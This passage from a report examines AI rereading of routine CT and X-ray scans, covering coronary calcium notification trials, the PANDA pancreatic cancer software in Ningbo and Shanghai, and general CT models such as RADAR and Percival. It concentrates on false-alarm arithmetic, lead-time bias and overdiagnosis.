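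The notification trials increased treatment because they contacted only people with calcium. In a screening trial, someone who would have been recommended a statin based on a risk calculator can avoid it if their calcium score is zero. An archive programme that contacts only people with calcium can lead to more treatment but not less. It can't easily reassure everyone else, because an ordinary chest CT can miss small amounts of calcium.

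A rough calculation shows how far prescriptions may be from prevented events:

$$E = N \times p \times a \times r \times s$$

Here $E$ is the number of people who avoid an event, $N$ the number notified, $p$ the extra share who receive a prescription, $a$ the share of those who keep taking the drug, $r$ their risk of an event over ten years and $s$ the fraction of events that the statin prevents. NOTIFY-1 puts $p$ at about 0.44. Suppose that $a$ is 0.6, close to the CorCal figure, and that $s$ is 0.25. For 1,000 people notified, the results at two levels of risk would be:

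| Over ten years, using the assumed figures | Risk of 8% | Risk of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra people who keep taking a statin | 264 | 264 |
| Would have an event without it | 21 | 8 |
| Avoid an event because of it | 5 | 2 |
| Take it without avoiding an event | 259 | 262 |

At NOTIFY-1's rate of testing, about 128 more of the 1,000 people would have heart tests. If a hospital could match AI INFORM's results for both treatment and imaging, it would achieve nearly the same rise in treatment with no extra imaging. The benefit could be larger than the table shows if patients took a stronger statin, or if it continued beyond ten years, but would be smaller if adherence fell.

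### Who may take a statin without benefit

Even at the higher risk, the statin prevents no event in ten years for about 98% of the people in the table who keep taking it. That is normal for preventive medicine, and no doctor can identify the few who will benefit. But a statin can cause side effects such as muscle pain, and a person who had a chest CT for a cough may now take one for decades. A hospital that tells patients their arteries contain calcium should also tell them how likely they are to benefit from a statin.

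That likelihood depends on more than the calcium. Northwestern University Feinberg School of Medicine's *Assessing the Benefit of Heart Calcium Scans* (2026) describes a study that followed more than 6,000 American adults for ten years. The researchers began with PREVENT, a calculator that uses routine information such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol. Adding the calcium score only slightly improved its ability to distinguish people who would have a heart attack or stroke from those who wouldn't. That ability rose from 0.73 to 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

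Calcium added more information for people at borderline or intermediate risk according to PREVENT, roughly 3% to 9% over ten years. Guidelines already recommend a statin for people at high risk, whatever the scan shows. Nilay Shah, the study's senior author, warns of unnecessary tests with unclear benefit for people at low risk. An archive reread requires no new scan, but it can still lead to treatment and follow-up tests that are unlikely to help.

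These results suggest that a hospital should calculate each patient's current risk before sending a message. The 2026 guideline lets American doctors consider treatment from a ten-year risk of 3% on PREVENT, according to epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026). That is roughly equivalent to 7.5% on the older calculator, because PREVENT gives lower estimates. A hospital that used the old threshold with PREVENT would leave out many people who are eligible under the guideline.

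Some patients with a high predicted risk who are not taking a statin may have already declined one. Learning the result of an old scan would not necessarily give them a reason to change their minds. Others may be near the end of life. *Coronary artery calcium score* suggests that finding calcium may add nothing for someone expected to live less than six months, but it warns against ignoring calcium in everyone with cancer, since many survive and later have heart disease.

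Worry is another possible harm. In ROBINSCA, people told they had a high calcium score were slightly more anxious than those with a low score or an ordinary risk result, but the difference was too small to matter clinically. But these people had agreed to heart screening, and an unexpected message about an old scan may cause more worry.

### Larger trials

Stanford researchers have designed a much larger trial, also called NOTIFY, to test whether notification prevents deaths, heart attacks and strokes. BiotechHunter's *NOTIFY (New Observations Taking Information From Yesterday)* says the trial plans to enrol 40,000 people and end in June 2032. Participants would need to have had a lung cancer screening scan in the previous five years and a calcium score above 100. They could not have any known disease caused by atherosclerosis or be receiving cholesterol treatment.

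In the notification group, patients and their clinicians would both receive the calcium result, a marked image and specific advice on statin doses. In the comparison group, clinicians would receive a general reminder to assess risk and discuss prevention, and patients would receive no message. The trial would therefore test all these differences together and could not separate the effect of the calcium result from that of writing to patients.

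It is unclear whether NOTIFY will go ahead. BiotechHunter describes it as not yet recruiting, but Syfrah (2023), another trial directory, labels it withdrawn.

HEARTWISE, a second Stanford-led trial, is planned to include 120,000 people with chest CTs up to two years old, according to UCLA's *Health Enhanced Artery Risk Tracking With Widespread Implementation and Screening Effort*. It was not yet accepting patients when UCLA described it. People without diagnosed atherosclerotic disease need a calcium score of at least 100 to qualify, while those with a diagnosis can qualify with any visible calcium. Everyone must also have seen a clinician in the health system in the past two years, and have either an LDL cholesterol of at least 70 mg/dL or no LDL measurement in that period.

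HEARTWISE will randomise whether patients and clinicians hear about the calcium immediately or six months later. The researchers will compare cholesterol treatment, clinic visits, cardiology referrals and heart tests between the groups. With so many participants, the trial should estimate extra testing far more precisely than NOTIFY-1 could. But the comparison group will also be told after six months, which leaves little time to detect any difference in heart attacks.

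## Pancreatic and lung cancer: AI flags on routine scans in China and Europe

Doctors can act on coronary calcium years after the scan, but pancreatic cancer allows much less delay. More than 80% of Chinese patients learn they have it at an advanced stage, and fewer than one in ten survive five years. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises American doctors on screening, recommends against widespread testing for it. According to R&D World, the available tests can be invasive and sometimes lead to unnecessary and risky treatment. The Chinese technology company Alibaba has developed PANDA, software that searches for the disease on CT scans taken for other reasons. Hospitals mostly run it on new scans, which is opportunistic screening rather than archive rereading, but the results show how many flags and follow-up tests it takes to find a rare cancer.

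### How Alibaba trained PANDA

Doctors usually diagnose pancreatic tumours with contrast CT, in which an injected dye makes the tumour stand out from the tissue around it. Plain CT, which uses no dye, is cheaper and much more common, but it shows an early tumour in almost the same shade of grey as the healthy pancreas. This made it hard to train software, because radiologists couldn't outline tumours they couldn't see.

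Alibaba's engineers solved the problem by using patients who had had both a contrast CT and a plain CT. *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. Doctors outlined each tumour on the contrast CT. A program then aligned the patient's two scans, a step called image registration, and copied the outline onto the plain CT. The training set covered 3,208 patients from one Shanghai centre. Pathologists had confirmed each lesion after surgery, and patients counted as normal only after two years of follow-up.

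PANDA first locates the pancreas, then checks it for abnormalities, and finally sorts any it finds into one of eight groups. These include ductal adenocarcinoma, the most common and deadliest pancreatic cancer, as well as rarer tumours, benign cysts and chronic inflammation.

The engineers first tuned the software to a specificity of 99%. According to 陈 (2026) in *阿里达摩院医疗 AI，十年拼出一张图*, a history of Alibaba's medical research, that was too low because there is only about one case of pancreatic cancer per 10,000 people, so the software would raise roughly 100 false flags for each cancer. The engineers therefore retrained it on its own mistakes and aimed for 99.9%.

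### What the 2023 paper found

Cao and colleagues asked 33 radiologists to read 291 plain CT scans, 60% of which showed a pancreatic lesion. PANDA's sensitivity for ductal adenocarcinoma was 34 percentage points higher than the radiologists' average, and its specificity was 6 points higher. But radiologists don't normally diagnose pancreatic tumours from plain CT, and some of the readers were still in training. Wang's New York Times report, *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*, quotes Diane Simeone, a pancreatic surgeon in San Diego, who thought well-trained radiologists should have found some of the tumours "super obvious".

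The researchers also ran PANDA on stored scans from 20,530 consecutive patients at a Shanghai hospital with a specialist pancreatic centre. In 16,420 of these patients, the original version produced 156 false positives, a specificity of 99.0%. A panel of specialists found that 80 of the 156 patients had some other disease in or near the pancreas, and leaving those cases out raised the specificity to 99.5%. The often-quoted specificity of 99.9% was adjusted in the same way, and it comes from an upgraded version that the researchers tested on only the other 4,110 patients.

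The adjustment makes sense for judging whether the software reacted to something real, but a hospital planning its workload needs the unadjusted figure because someone has to check the excluded flags too.

When the original version identified a lesion as ductal adenocarcinoma, it was right 56% of the time. That share is very high for such a rare disease, and it reflects how common the cancer was among the hospital's patients (44 of 16,420). Cao and colleagues expect the share to fall to about 10% in the general population, where they estimate a prevalence of 13 per 100,000 adults. Screening 100,000 people would then produce about 11 true positives and 100 false positives.

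### Ningbo: 1,400 flags and about two dozen cancers

The Affiliated People's Hospital of Ningbo University, in eastern China, began using PANDA in a clinical trial in November 2024. The software reads chest and abdominal CT scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. Zhu Kelei, who heads the pancreatic department, and his team review the scans it marks as high-risk and call patients in if necessary. Zhu gave Wang results covering a little over a year.

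| Stage in Ningbo | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| CT scans analysed | over 180,000 | |
| Scans flagged | about 1,400 | 0.78% |
| Judged to need follow-up | about 300 | 21% |
| Pancreatic cancers | about 24 | 8% |

Only about 1.7% of the flags led to a cancer diagnosis. Of the roughly two dozen cancers, 14 were at an early stage and 20 were ductal adenocarcinomas.

The 8% may be too low, because the hospital doesn't have enough staff to contact everyone who needs follow-up. Zhu also said that some patients may refuse to come because they suspect the hospital of trying to make money. Some of the 300 may therefore have an undiagnosed cancer. The figures also don't include cancers that PANDA missed, since counting those would require following the patients whose scans it did not flag.

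### Why there were more false alarms than the paper suggests

At a specificity of 99.9%, about 180 of Ningbo's 180,000 scans would have been falsely flagged. If every flag that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis counts as false, there were nearly 1,400 false flags, or 7.6 per 1,000 scans, which corresponds to a specificity of about 99.2%.

Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a false positive. Cao and colleagues measured whether PANDA could detect any pancreatic lesion, so a flag for a benign cyst counted as correct. In the Ningbo arithmetic, that flag counts as false because the patient doesn't have cancer. Zhu said that PANDA also sometimes flags pancreatitis, a real disease that inflames the pancreas. By the stricter Ningbo standard, the original version of PANDA did worse in Shanghai than PANDA did in Ningbo. It flagged about 300 of the 16,420 Shanghai patients,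 or nearly 2%, and only about 40 of those flagged had ductal adenocarcinoma.

Ningbo's scanners and patients also differ from those in Shanghai, and software often does worse in a new hospital. Researchers can't separate this effect from that of the definitions unless the hospital publishes what the doctors concluded about each of the 1,400 flags.

### From 24 cancers to 84

By early August 2026 the count had risen to 84 pancreatic cancers in over 240,000 scans, 43 of them early, according to the Hangzhou newspaper article *AI医生的“全科时代”来了* (夏, 2026). If both counts measured the same thing, the rate rose from about 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the first 180,000 scans to 1 per 1,000 in the last 60,000 (60 cancers), which is too large a rise to be explained by chance.

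The smaller count may cover only cancers that doctors had overlooked. *改写着『生死簿』*, a Shanghai newspaper feature (郜 and 张, 2026), also reports 24 overlooked lesions in 180,000 scans. The 84 may include every cancer that PANDA flagged, including those a radiologist had already noticed.

The background rate supports this reading. Twenty-four cancers in 180,000 scans is 13 per 100,000, about the same as the yearly rate of new cases in the whole population. People who have hospital CT scans are older and sicker than average, so their scans should contain more cancers than that. Qian (2025) also distinguished the two kinds of finding in an early report, *Chinese Hospital Takes AI Leap, Detects Six Early Cases of Pancreatic Cancer*, writing that routine examination had missed only two of the first six early cancers. If the August rate had applied throughout, PANDA would have flagged about 63 cancers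 in the first 180,000 scans. Twenty-four is 38% of that number, close to the two in six that Qian reported.

However, Wang's report fits this explanation less well. Wang wrote that PANDA helped doctors detect the two dozen cancers and that only "several" of the scans had raised no alarm before. Some patients flagged in 2025 may also have had their diagnosis confirmed in 2026, and a newer version of the software may have found more. Until the hospital explains how it counted, we can't treat the 84 as the number of cancers doctors would have missed without AI.

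### How soon patients heard

Qiu Sijun, a retired bricklayer, went to the Ningbo hospital for a diabetes check, and Zhu called him three days later. *AI对付癌症，已经快进到“看脸”了* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a man of 65 who came in with dizziness. PANDA marked a spot of about 1.5 cm on his plain scan, and his doctors promptly arranged a contrast CT. The hospital has not published a typical interval between scan and follow-up, but these cases suggest it is days rather than months.

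Cao and colleagues' study in Shanghai came closer to archive rereading. In the 16,420 patients, PANDA found 26 lesions that doctors had missed when they first read the scans. Thirteen were benign cysts and one was a ductal adenocarcinoma. Doctors had found eight of the 26 by the time the researchers ran the software. The researchers invited the remaining patients for an MRI, but only one came, which they attribute to the COVID-19 pandemic.

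That patient, aged 57, had had a chest CT at a health check seven months earlier. Surgeons removed a 1.5 cm neuroendocrine tumour, a rarer and usually less aggressive cancer than ductal adenocarcinoma. It was the lowest grade and had not returned six months later. Length bias would make slow tumours like this one more likely to turn up on old scans. Nobody can tell whether it would have harmed the patient if left untreated.

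Rereading much older scans would probably come too late for most dangerous pancreatic cancers. Kai Cao, the paper's lead author, looked up a CT scan of a former teacher who had died of the disease. The scan, taken for a lung nodule ten months before the cancer diagnosis, showed slight changes in the pancreas, and PANDA flagged it. Mayo Clinic researchers in the United States report that their software can detect signs up to three years before diagnosis. Most cancers that are dangerous now, then, would not have been visible on a scan from five years ago. Most of those that were visible would have caused symptoms by now, but the software could still flag the benign cysts.

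### Testing the survival figures from Shanghai

夏 reports that in a Shanghai trial, 90% of the screened group survived one year, compared with 49% of a control group. The article doesn't name the study or describe how the researchers chose either group. Lead time alone could produce a gap of this size.

Suppose that patients diagnosed through symptoms die at a steady rate, so that 49% are alive after a year. Suppose also that screening brings each diagnosis forward by $L$ months, that nobody dies during those months, and that treatment does not delay a single death. One-year survival after a screening diagnosis would then be

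$$S = 0.49^{(12-L)/12}$$

| Lead time | One-year survival with no death delayed |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| 3 months | 59% |
| 6 months | 70% |
| 9 months | 84% |
| 10 months | 89% |
| 12 months | 100% |

A lead time of just over ten months would explain the whole difference. One that long is plausible, because the scan of Cao's teacher showed changes ten months before the diagnosis.

Selection could also widen the gap, because people well enough to attend a health check and return when a hospital calls tend to be fitter than people who arrive with jaundice and weight loss. If the screened group included neuroendocrine tumours like Qiu's, that would raise its survival further. A fair comparison would count pancreatic cancer deaths among everyone offered AI reading, including those whose cancer the software missed, and among everyone not offered it.

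Earlier diagnosis may still help many of these patients. Of the 84 people in Ningbo, 38 (45%) had surgery intended to cure them, whereas most patients learn of their cancer too late for such surgery. Cao and colleagues also cite a study of people at high risk, in which median survival was 9.8 years when surveillance found the cancer and 1.5 years when it did not. If signs appear at most about three years before diagnosis, lead time can't explain all of that gap, although slower-growing tumours might explain some of it.

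Overdiagnosis is less of a worry with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma than with thyroid cancer, because it rarely stays harmless. But PANDA sometimes leads to a very early diagnosis. 陈 describes a 75-year-old woman whose chest CT did not include her tumour. The software flagged a widened pancreatic duct, which can result from a tumour blocking it. Surgeons removed a 1.8 cm lump, of which only 1 mm was cancer. She probably benefited, but nobody knows how long such a small cancer would have taken to cause symptoms.

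### What a false alarm leads to

The doctors in Ningbo dismissed about 1,100 of the 1,400 flags without needing to call the patient. In the Shanghai study, radiologists could easily rule out 70 of the 76 false positives that remained after the adjustment.

The rest have to be called before they can be tested. Cao told 郜 and 张 that the most anxious people are the radiologists, who must decide whether to call a patient when the software has flagged a scan on which they can find nothing wrong. He and his colleagues are training software to turn a plain CT into an imitation of a contrast CT, so that the radiologist has something to look at. The imitation could help locate the suspicious spot, but it shouldn't count as confirmation, because it contains no new information about the patient.

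BiotechHunter's *AI-powered Early Detection for Pancreatic Cancer Via Non-contrast CT* describes the follow-up in a study at Shanghai's Changhai Hospital. Two radiologists independently review each flagged scan. If they strongly suspect a lesion, the patient comes back for blood tests and a contrast CT or MRI. Some patients also have endoscopic ultrasound, in which a doctor passes a flexible tube with an ultrasound probe through the mouth into the stomach and may draw cells from the pancreas with a needle. If the tests find nothing, doctors still follow the patient for at least a year.

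Each follow-up step has risks or side effects. Contrast CT involves more radiation than plain CT, and the dye makes some people feel sick or hot. Needle sampling can cause bleeding or pancreatitis. If doctors still can't rule out cancer, a surgeon may remove part of the pancreas, and the pathologist may find only a benign cyst. None of the reports on Ningbo includes the number of patients who had an operation for something harmless.

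Ajit Goenka, a Mayo Clinic radiologist, told Wang that hundreds of people in Ningbo may have "faced the terror of a potential pancreatic cancer diagnosis" only to learn that they were healthy. The number is at most about 276 (the 300 selected for follow-up minus the 24 with cancer), or 11 to 12 people for each cancer found. It is lower if the hospital never reached some of those 276.

Pancreatic cysts can keep patients in follow-up for years. Ding Zhen, an endoscopy specialist in Guangzhou, says that they are common, that very few become cancerous, and that a yearly check is safe for a cyst of about 1 cm (人民网's *早期胰腺癌不易察觉 高危人群宜每年筛查* (2026)). A 60-year-old could therefore have 20 or more scans for a cyst that never changes. As with small thyroid nodules, a hospital could set the software not to flag small, simple cysts, at the risk of missing a few that turn cancerous.

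### The million-patient trial

Zhejiang University planned a trial with one million participants, according to BiotechHunter's *Research of the Application of Pancreatic Cancer Screening Artificial Intelligence Model*. A 2024 trial record with the same title describes randomly assigning radiologists, rather than patients, to groups. One group would see PANDA's results while writing reports. That design could show whether radiologists find more cancers with the software, but showing whether fewer people die would require long follow-up of the patients.

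The university has since cut the plan to 100,000 people and dropped the comparison group. In the revised study, researchers will first run two versions of the software on stored scans. Doctors will then use the newer version in real time and recall patients with a suspected cancer that the original report left out or that nobody acted on.

Changhai Hospital is leading a study of 400,000 people aged 50 and over at five sites, including Ningbo. *AI-enhanced low-dose CT to screen for pancreatic cancer* lists the study's main outcomes as the number of cancers detected and the positive predictive value. The study should give a much better estimate of false alarms than the Ningbo counts, but it has no unscreened group either.

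A trial that measured deaths would have to be very large. At 13 new cases per 100,000 people a year, a trial of a million people split into two equal groups would see only about 65 cases a year in each group. Researchers could enroll fewer people if they recruited those at higher risk, such as people with a family history of the disease.

### Bowel and liver cancer

Alibaba has also built software for other cancers. At Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, its bowel cancer model flagged a chest CT scan of a 48-year-old man who had been in a traffic accident. The edge of the scan showed a short piece of his colon. Doctors called him back and found a stage II cancer, which had not spread to the lymph nodes. The hospital has found bowel cancer in 41 people without symptoms this way, according to 财经网's *阿里肠癌AI上海新华医院试点，及时“扫到”41名无症状患者* (2026). The article is company publicity and doesn't give the number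 of scans the software read or the number of people who had follow-up tests that found no cancer.

In a separate set of 27,000 patients, 凤凰网 reports, the software found five bowel cancers that doctors had missed. At its stated specificity of 99.8%, it would also have produced roughly 54 false flags, or 11 for each missed cancer it found. The usual next test is a colonoscopy, which is unpleasant but already recommended as screening for many older people. In Shanghai, more than half of those who should have one haven't had it on time. For them, a false flag leads to a test they were due anyway, unlike a false pancreatic flag that leads to endoscopic ultrasound.

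In two months, the liver model, DAMO LiON, analysed contrast CT scans from more than 10,000 patients and helped doctors find 15 overlooked tumours, averaging about 1 cm across (Xinhua's *Chinese AI diagnostic model detects 15 missed liver cancer cases* (2026)). All 15 were metastases, cancers that had spread to the liver from elsewhere, and finding them changed the patients' treatment. Missing a metastasis on a new scan can lead doctors to choose the wrong operation or drug, so the case for a second reading is strong. If the scan were several years old, doctors would usually know about the metastasis already.

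When several models run on each scan, their false alarms add up. In Yuhang, a district of Hangzhou, Alibaba's software checks plain CT scans for several cancers at once and marks suspicious areas within two minutes. Of 145,900 scans since May 2026, it rated more than 3,400 as high-risk and about 10,500 as medium-risk, together 9.5% (王, 吴 and 张, 2026, *一次CT多种疾病同步筛查*). Doctors had confirmed 130 cancers and other critical illnesses, fewer than one for every 100 flags, though some patients may still be waiting for tests. The flag rate is 12 times Ningbo's.

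### Chest X-rays in Central and Eastern Europe

The European study of routine chest X-rays covered 41 hospitals. X-rays are cheaper than CT but show much less. Cipriano reports that radiologists reviewed the images and an external panel reviewed the AI-flagged ones again. Doctors then referred patients with suspicious findings for CT, PET, biopsy or bronchoscopy (an examination of the airways with a thin camera). Like the patients in Ningbo, they had follow-up soon after a new image.

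| | Ningbo, plain CT | Europe, chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Images | over 180,000 | 494,688 |
| Selected for follow-up | about 300 | 4,288 |
| Cancers | about 24 | 209 |
| Cancers per 1,000 images | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Share of those selected who had cancer | 8% | 4.9% |

The 4.9% is best compared with Ningbo's figure after people had reviewed the flags (8%), not the earlier 1.7%, because it was also calculated after human review. Cipriano doesn't give the number of flags before that review. For each newly diagnosed cancer, about 20 other people were selected for follow-up but had no new cancer diagnosis.

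Radiologists would have noticed some of the 209 previously undiagnosed cancers without AI, but the study had no group of X-rays read without it, so the number is unknown. The software may help people whom lung screening excludes. Of the 189 patients with usable data, 45.5% were outside the Czech screening programme's age range of 55 to 75. The oldest of these patients, though, are also more likely to be overdiagnosed.

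Daniel Kvak, who presented the study, is chief technology officer of Carebot, which makes the software. He suggested that the software finds patients earlier, because 44.1% of those with a first diagnosis of lung cancer were at stages I to III, compared with 29.3% of people whose cancer was already known or treated. But people who already have lung cancer may be having an X-ray because it has come back or spread, so more of them will be at stage IV. The right comparison would be with people newly diagnosed at similar hospitals without AI.

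Even with a proper comparison group, a larger share of early cancers wouldn't prove a benefit. Suppose that 100 people have lung cancer, 30 of them at stages I to III. If AI finds another 25 early cancers that would never have caused harm, the early share rises from 30% to 44% (55 of 125), but 70 people still have stage IV cancer. CT screening of women in Taiwan produced the same pattern. To show that the flags help patients, the European researchers would need to find fewer stage IV cancers per 100,000 people in hospitals that use the software, and eventually fewer deaths.

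## General CT models: checking one scan for more than a hundred conditions

PANDA searches one organ, so a hospital that also wants to look for liver or bowel disease needs other programs. In 2026 two research groups published general models, which check a CT scan for many conditions at once. DAMO RADAR, made by Alibaba's research arm DAMO Academy and hospitals in Zhejiang, appeared in *Science* in September. Percival, from the University of Pennsylvania, appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in October. Both groups developed their models on stored scans, as research rather than patient care.

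### How RADAR learned from radiology reports

To train a single-disease model, doctors usually have to outline thousands of lesions by hand. 澎湃新闻 (2026) reports in *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* that, according to DAMO Academy, this takes about two years per disease. RADAR instead learned from reports that radiologists had already written. According to its release page, *RADAR*, the training set contained more than 400,000 contrast CT scans of the abdomen, which yielded 15 million pairs of organ images and text, or about 37 per scan.

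赵 (2026), in *一个模型能识别146种病症，登上《科学》后开源*, explains why the engineers trained the model organ by organ. Signs of disease take up a tiny part of a CT scan, so a model that compares whole scans with whole reports learns little. The engineers therefore divided each scan into organs and matched each organ with the part of the report that described it. During training, the model learns to rate a liver as a closer match to its own description than to another liver's. It can then score a new scan by how closely an organ resembles a given disease.

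This saves years of labelling, but the model may also learn the reports' omissions. If radiologists often leave spine fractures out of their reports, as they did in the Welsh study, a model trained on those reports has few labelled fractures to learn from.

### What RADAR's tests measured

The engineers evaluated RADAR on 146 conditions in 18 abdominal organs and structures. They measured its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. In nearly 40,000 examinations, the average AUC was 0.913. It was 0.904 for acute abdominal emergencies, which were not part of the original training. 夏 reports that the average has since risen to 0.95.

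RADAR was also compared with 26 radiologists, 11 senior and 15 junior, on the scans of 300 patients. On average it did better than 23 of them, and the three who did better than RADAR were all senior. When the radiologists used RADAR, their sensitivity rose by about 10% and they read each scan 30.7% faster. The Express Tribune's *Alibaba open-sources AI model detecting cancer, 150 medical conditions* (2026) describes the gain in sensitivity as 10% fewer missed diagnoses, but the two aren't the same. If sensitivity rose from 70% to 77%, for example, missed diagnoses would fall from 30% to 23%, a drop of nearly a quarter. The gain in sensitivity also doesn't show whether the radiologists raised more false alarms.

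In ordinary practice, the radiologists would have had more information about each patient, such as symptoms and blood results. According to the study's registry entry, *Rapid Abdominal Diagnosis With AI & Radiology* (2025), the model is judged against expert radiologists' consensus reports. RADAR's accuracy therefore measures how often it agrees with experts, and the study can't show whether RADAR's findings would help patients live longer or better.

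RADAR's makers present it as an aid to doctors. Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the Zhejiang hospital that led the work, compares it to a navigation system (quoted in 陈 (2026), *一个模型能看超146种病！阿里巴巴达摩院医疗AI登上《科学》*). Zhang Ling of DAMO Academy says single-disease models are still the choice for precision, and general models for breadth. RADAR reads only contrast-enhanced CT, and 夏 reports that it is not yet suitable for screening large numbers of people without symptoms.

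That last limit matters for archives, even though most people who have a contrast CT of the abdomen have symptoms. If a patient was scanned for a suspected kidney stone, a hospital rereading the scan would look instead at the liver, pancreas and bowel, where nobody had suspected a problem. For those organs, the patient is much like a person without symptoms.

### Percival: links between scans and medical records

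Percival's developers trained it on roughly 400,000 CT scans from about 50,000 patients of one American health system. The scans came from a research collection that also holds medical information, so the model could connect patterns on a scan with laboratory results and later illness. Penn Medicine's *AI model can uncover unseen health issues in CT scans* (2026) reports that Percival found traces of chronic kidney disease and of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Charles Kahn, a radiologist who worked on the study, says the model can also help predict serious heart and liver complications.

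The announcement says that Percival detected pancreatic cancer, cirrhosis and bacterial pneumonia "much more reliably" than TotalSegmentator, but it gives no accuracy figures. TotalSegmentator is best known as a program for outlining organs, so beating it at recognising disease is a modest achievement. The developers are still testing Percival outside the clinic and hope to begin another test in early 2027. They are also studying whether data from several institutions would make it more robust.

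A CT scan doesn't record the heart's rhythm, so Percival must infer atrial fibrillation from other signs. It might pick up an enlarged heart chamber, which could be a useful clue, or a pacemaker, in which case the patient's doctors already know about the heart trouble. *Auditable CT Phenotyping Through Report-derived Radiological Observations* (2026) raises the general problem that a CT model can predict a diagnosis well by using features that merely accompany the disease. Such a model would score well in a test on old records but find few patients whom doctors had missed.

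### How false flags add up

Suppose that a model runs $n$ independent checks on a healthy person, each with specificity $s$. The chance of at least one false flag is

$$P = 1 - s^n$$

A specificity of 99% is good for a single test, but with 146 independent checks, a healthy person has a 77% chance ($1 - 0.99^{146}$) of at least one false flag. At 99.9% specificity, the chance is 14%.

In practice, a model's errors on different conditions are correlated. Breathing during the scan blurs several organs at once, and an unfamiliar scanner may distort many of the model's scores. One odd shadow beside the pancreas could trigger false flags for a tumour, a cyst and inflammation. False flags therefore cluster in the same people, and fewer people get at least one than if the errors were independent.

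Suppose that one scan in ten is hard to read and has a false flag rate of 5.5% per check, while the other scans have a rate of 0.5%. The average is still 1%, but the share of healthy people with at least one false flag falls from 77% to 57%. In the most extreme case, where every error falls on the same people, 1% of healthy people would be flagged, each 146 times.

At 99% specificity, 100,000 healthy people would get 146,000 false flags whether or not the errors cluster in the same scans. Clustering helps, though, if a radiologist can open a blurred scan once and dismiss all its flags together. RADAR's registry entry excludes scans spoiled by breathing or by arms left at the patient's sides. An archive contains such scans, so a hospital that doesn't remove them should expect more errors than the study found.

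### Why an average AUC cannot predict the number of flags

An AUC measures how well a model ranks patients. To flag patients, a hospital also has to choose a threshold. Depending on the threshold, a model with the same AUC can flag almost everyone or almost no one.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the threshold. Assume that the scores of people with and without a condition follow two bell curves of equal width. Then

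$$\text{sensitivity} = \Phi\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{specificity})\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every one of the 146 checks had an AUC of 0.913, the results would be:

| Specificity of each check | Sensitivity of each check | False flags per 1,000 healthy people | Healthy people with at least one, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
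| 90% | 74% | 14,600 | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 34% | 1,460 | 77% |
| 99.9% | 12% | 146 | 14% |

At the strictest threshold, the model would miss seven of every eight cases. With an AUC of 0.95, sensitivity at 99% specificity would be 50%. These figures assume that scores follow bell curves and are not RADAR's actual results. Real scores need not follow that pattern. A large tumour, for example, may score above any sensible threshold.

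The average also hides differences between conditions. If half the checks had an AUC of 0.99 and half had 0.836, the average would again be 0.913, but a hospital might want to use only the first half. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* describes a tool that checks chest and abdominal CT scans for 16 findings. A Moscow programme required it to reach an AUC of at least 0.81 for each finding, instead of setting a minimum for the average. Under the bell-curve assumption, though, a check that just met that requirement would detect 14% of cases at 99% specificity.

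To plan the work, a hospital needs to know how many of its own scans the model flags for each condition at the threshold the hospital will use. It also needs to know how many of the flagged conditions the original reports already mention.

### Lesions, measurements and risk scores

A doctor's options for following up a flag depend on what the model has produced. If it marks a lump in the liver, a radiologist can look at the lump on the scan, compare it with a later scan and, if necessary, arrange a biopsy to find out whether it is cancer.

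A measurement such as bone density or the width of the aorta has a value in every patient. The radiologist can check that the software measured the right place, and doctors have agreed on thresholds for further tests or treatment. The main uncertainty is whether a patient just past the threshold will benefit from them.

A risk score estimates the chance of a future illness. *Pillar-0* (2025), another general radiology model, predicts lung cancer years ahead. On scans from the National Lung Screening Trial, it beat Sybil, the previous best model, by 3 points on the C-index, a measure of how well a model ranks people by risk. A high score may not correspond to any spot on the scan, so a radiologist may have nothing to confirm or reject. Even if a later scan is clear, the score may still have been right, because it estimates the chance of cancer developing in the future.

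Risk scores can be useful for deciding who should have more screening, as in the Swedish trial that offered MRI to women with high AI scores, but they are less useful for old scans. If a model estimates a patient's six-year risk from a scan taken in 2021, most of that period will have passed by the end of 2026, and a patient who is still well will have avoided much of the risk.

### Pickhardt's case for measurements

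Perry Pickhardt, a radiologist at the University of Wisconsin, argues against confusing opportunistic screening with the pursuit of incidental lesions. He told RSNA that many unexpected lumps in the abdomen harm the patient only if the radiologist's response leads to needless tests. Opportunistic screening, in his sense, uses "tissue and organ measures present in all patients", such as bone density, to find people at risk of fractures or heart disease. The usual meaning is broader and would also include PANDA's search for tumours.

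However, measurements are not necessarily more accurate. In *Comp2Comp*, Rao, Jensen and colleagues (2026) tested a program that estimates bone density from existing CT scans. Against DXA in 371 patients, it had a sensitivity of 81.0% and a specificity of 78.4%. If 300 of 1,000 people had low bone density, it would correctly flag 243 and falsely flag 151, so nearly four in ten flags would be wrong. That is a far higher false flag rate than PANDA's.

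Pickhardt's distinction still holds for bone density, because a wrong flag does little harm. The next step is a DXA scan, which is quick, uses very little radiation and gives a clear answer. A wrong flag for pancreatic cancer can lead to an endoscopy and a needle biopsy. Low bone density found on an old scan is also more likely to still be present, since it rarely returns to normal without treatment.

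But a correct flag for low bone density can still lead to unnecessary treatment. The program in *Comp2Comp* flags anyone whose estimated density is more than one standard deviation below that of a healthy young adult. Doctors diagnose osteoporosis at 2.5 standard deviations below, so many of the correctly flagged patients have only mild bone loss and may not need a drug. A hospital could reduce this problem by flagging only patients with lower estimated densities, but it would then miss some people with osteoporosis.

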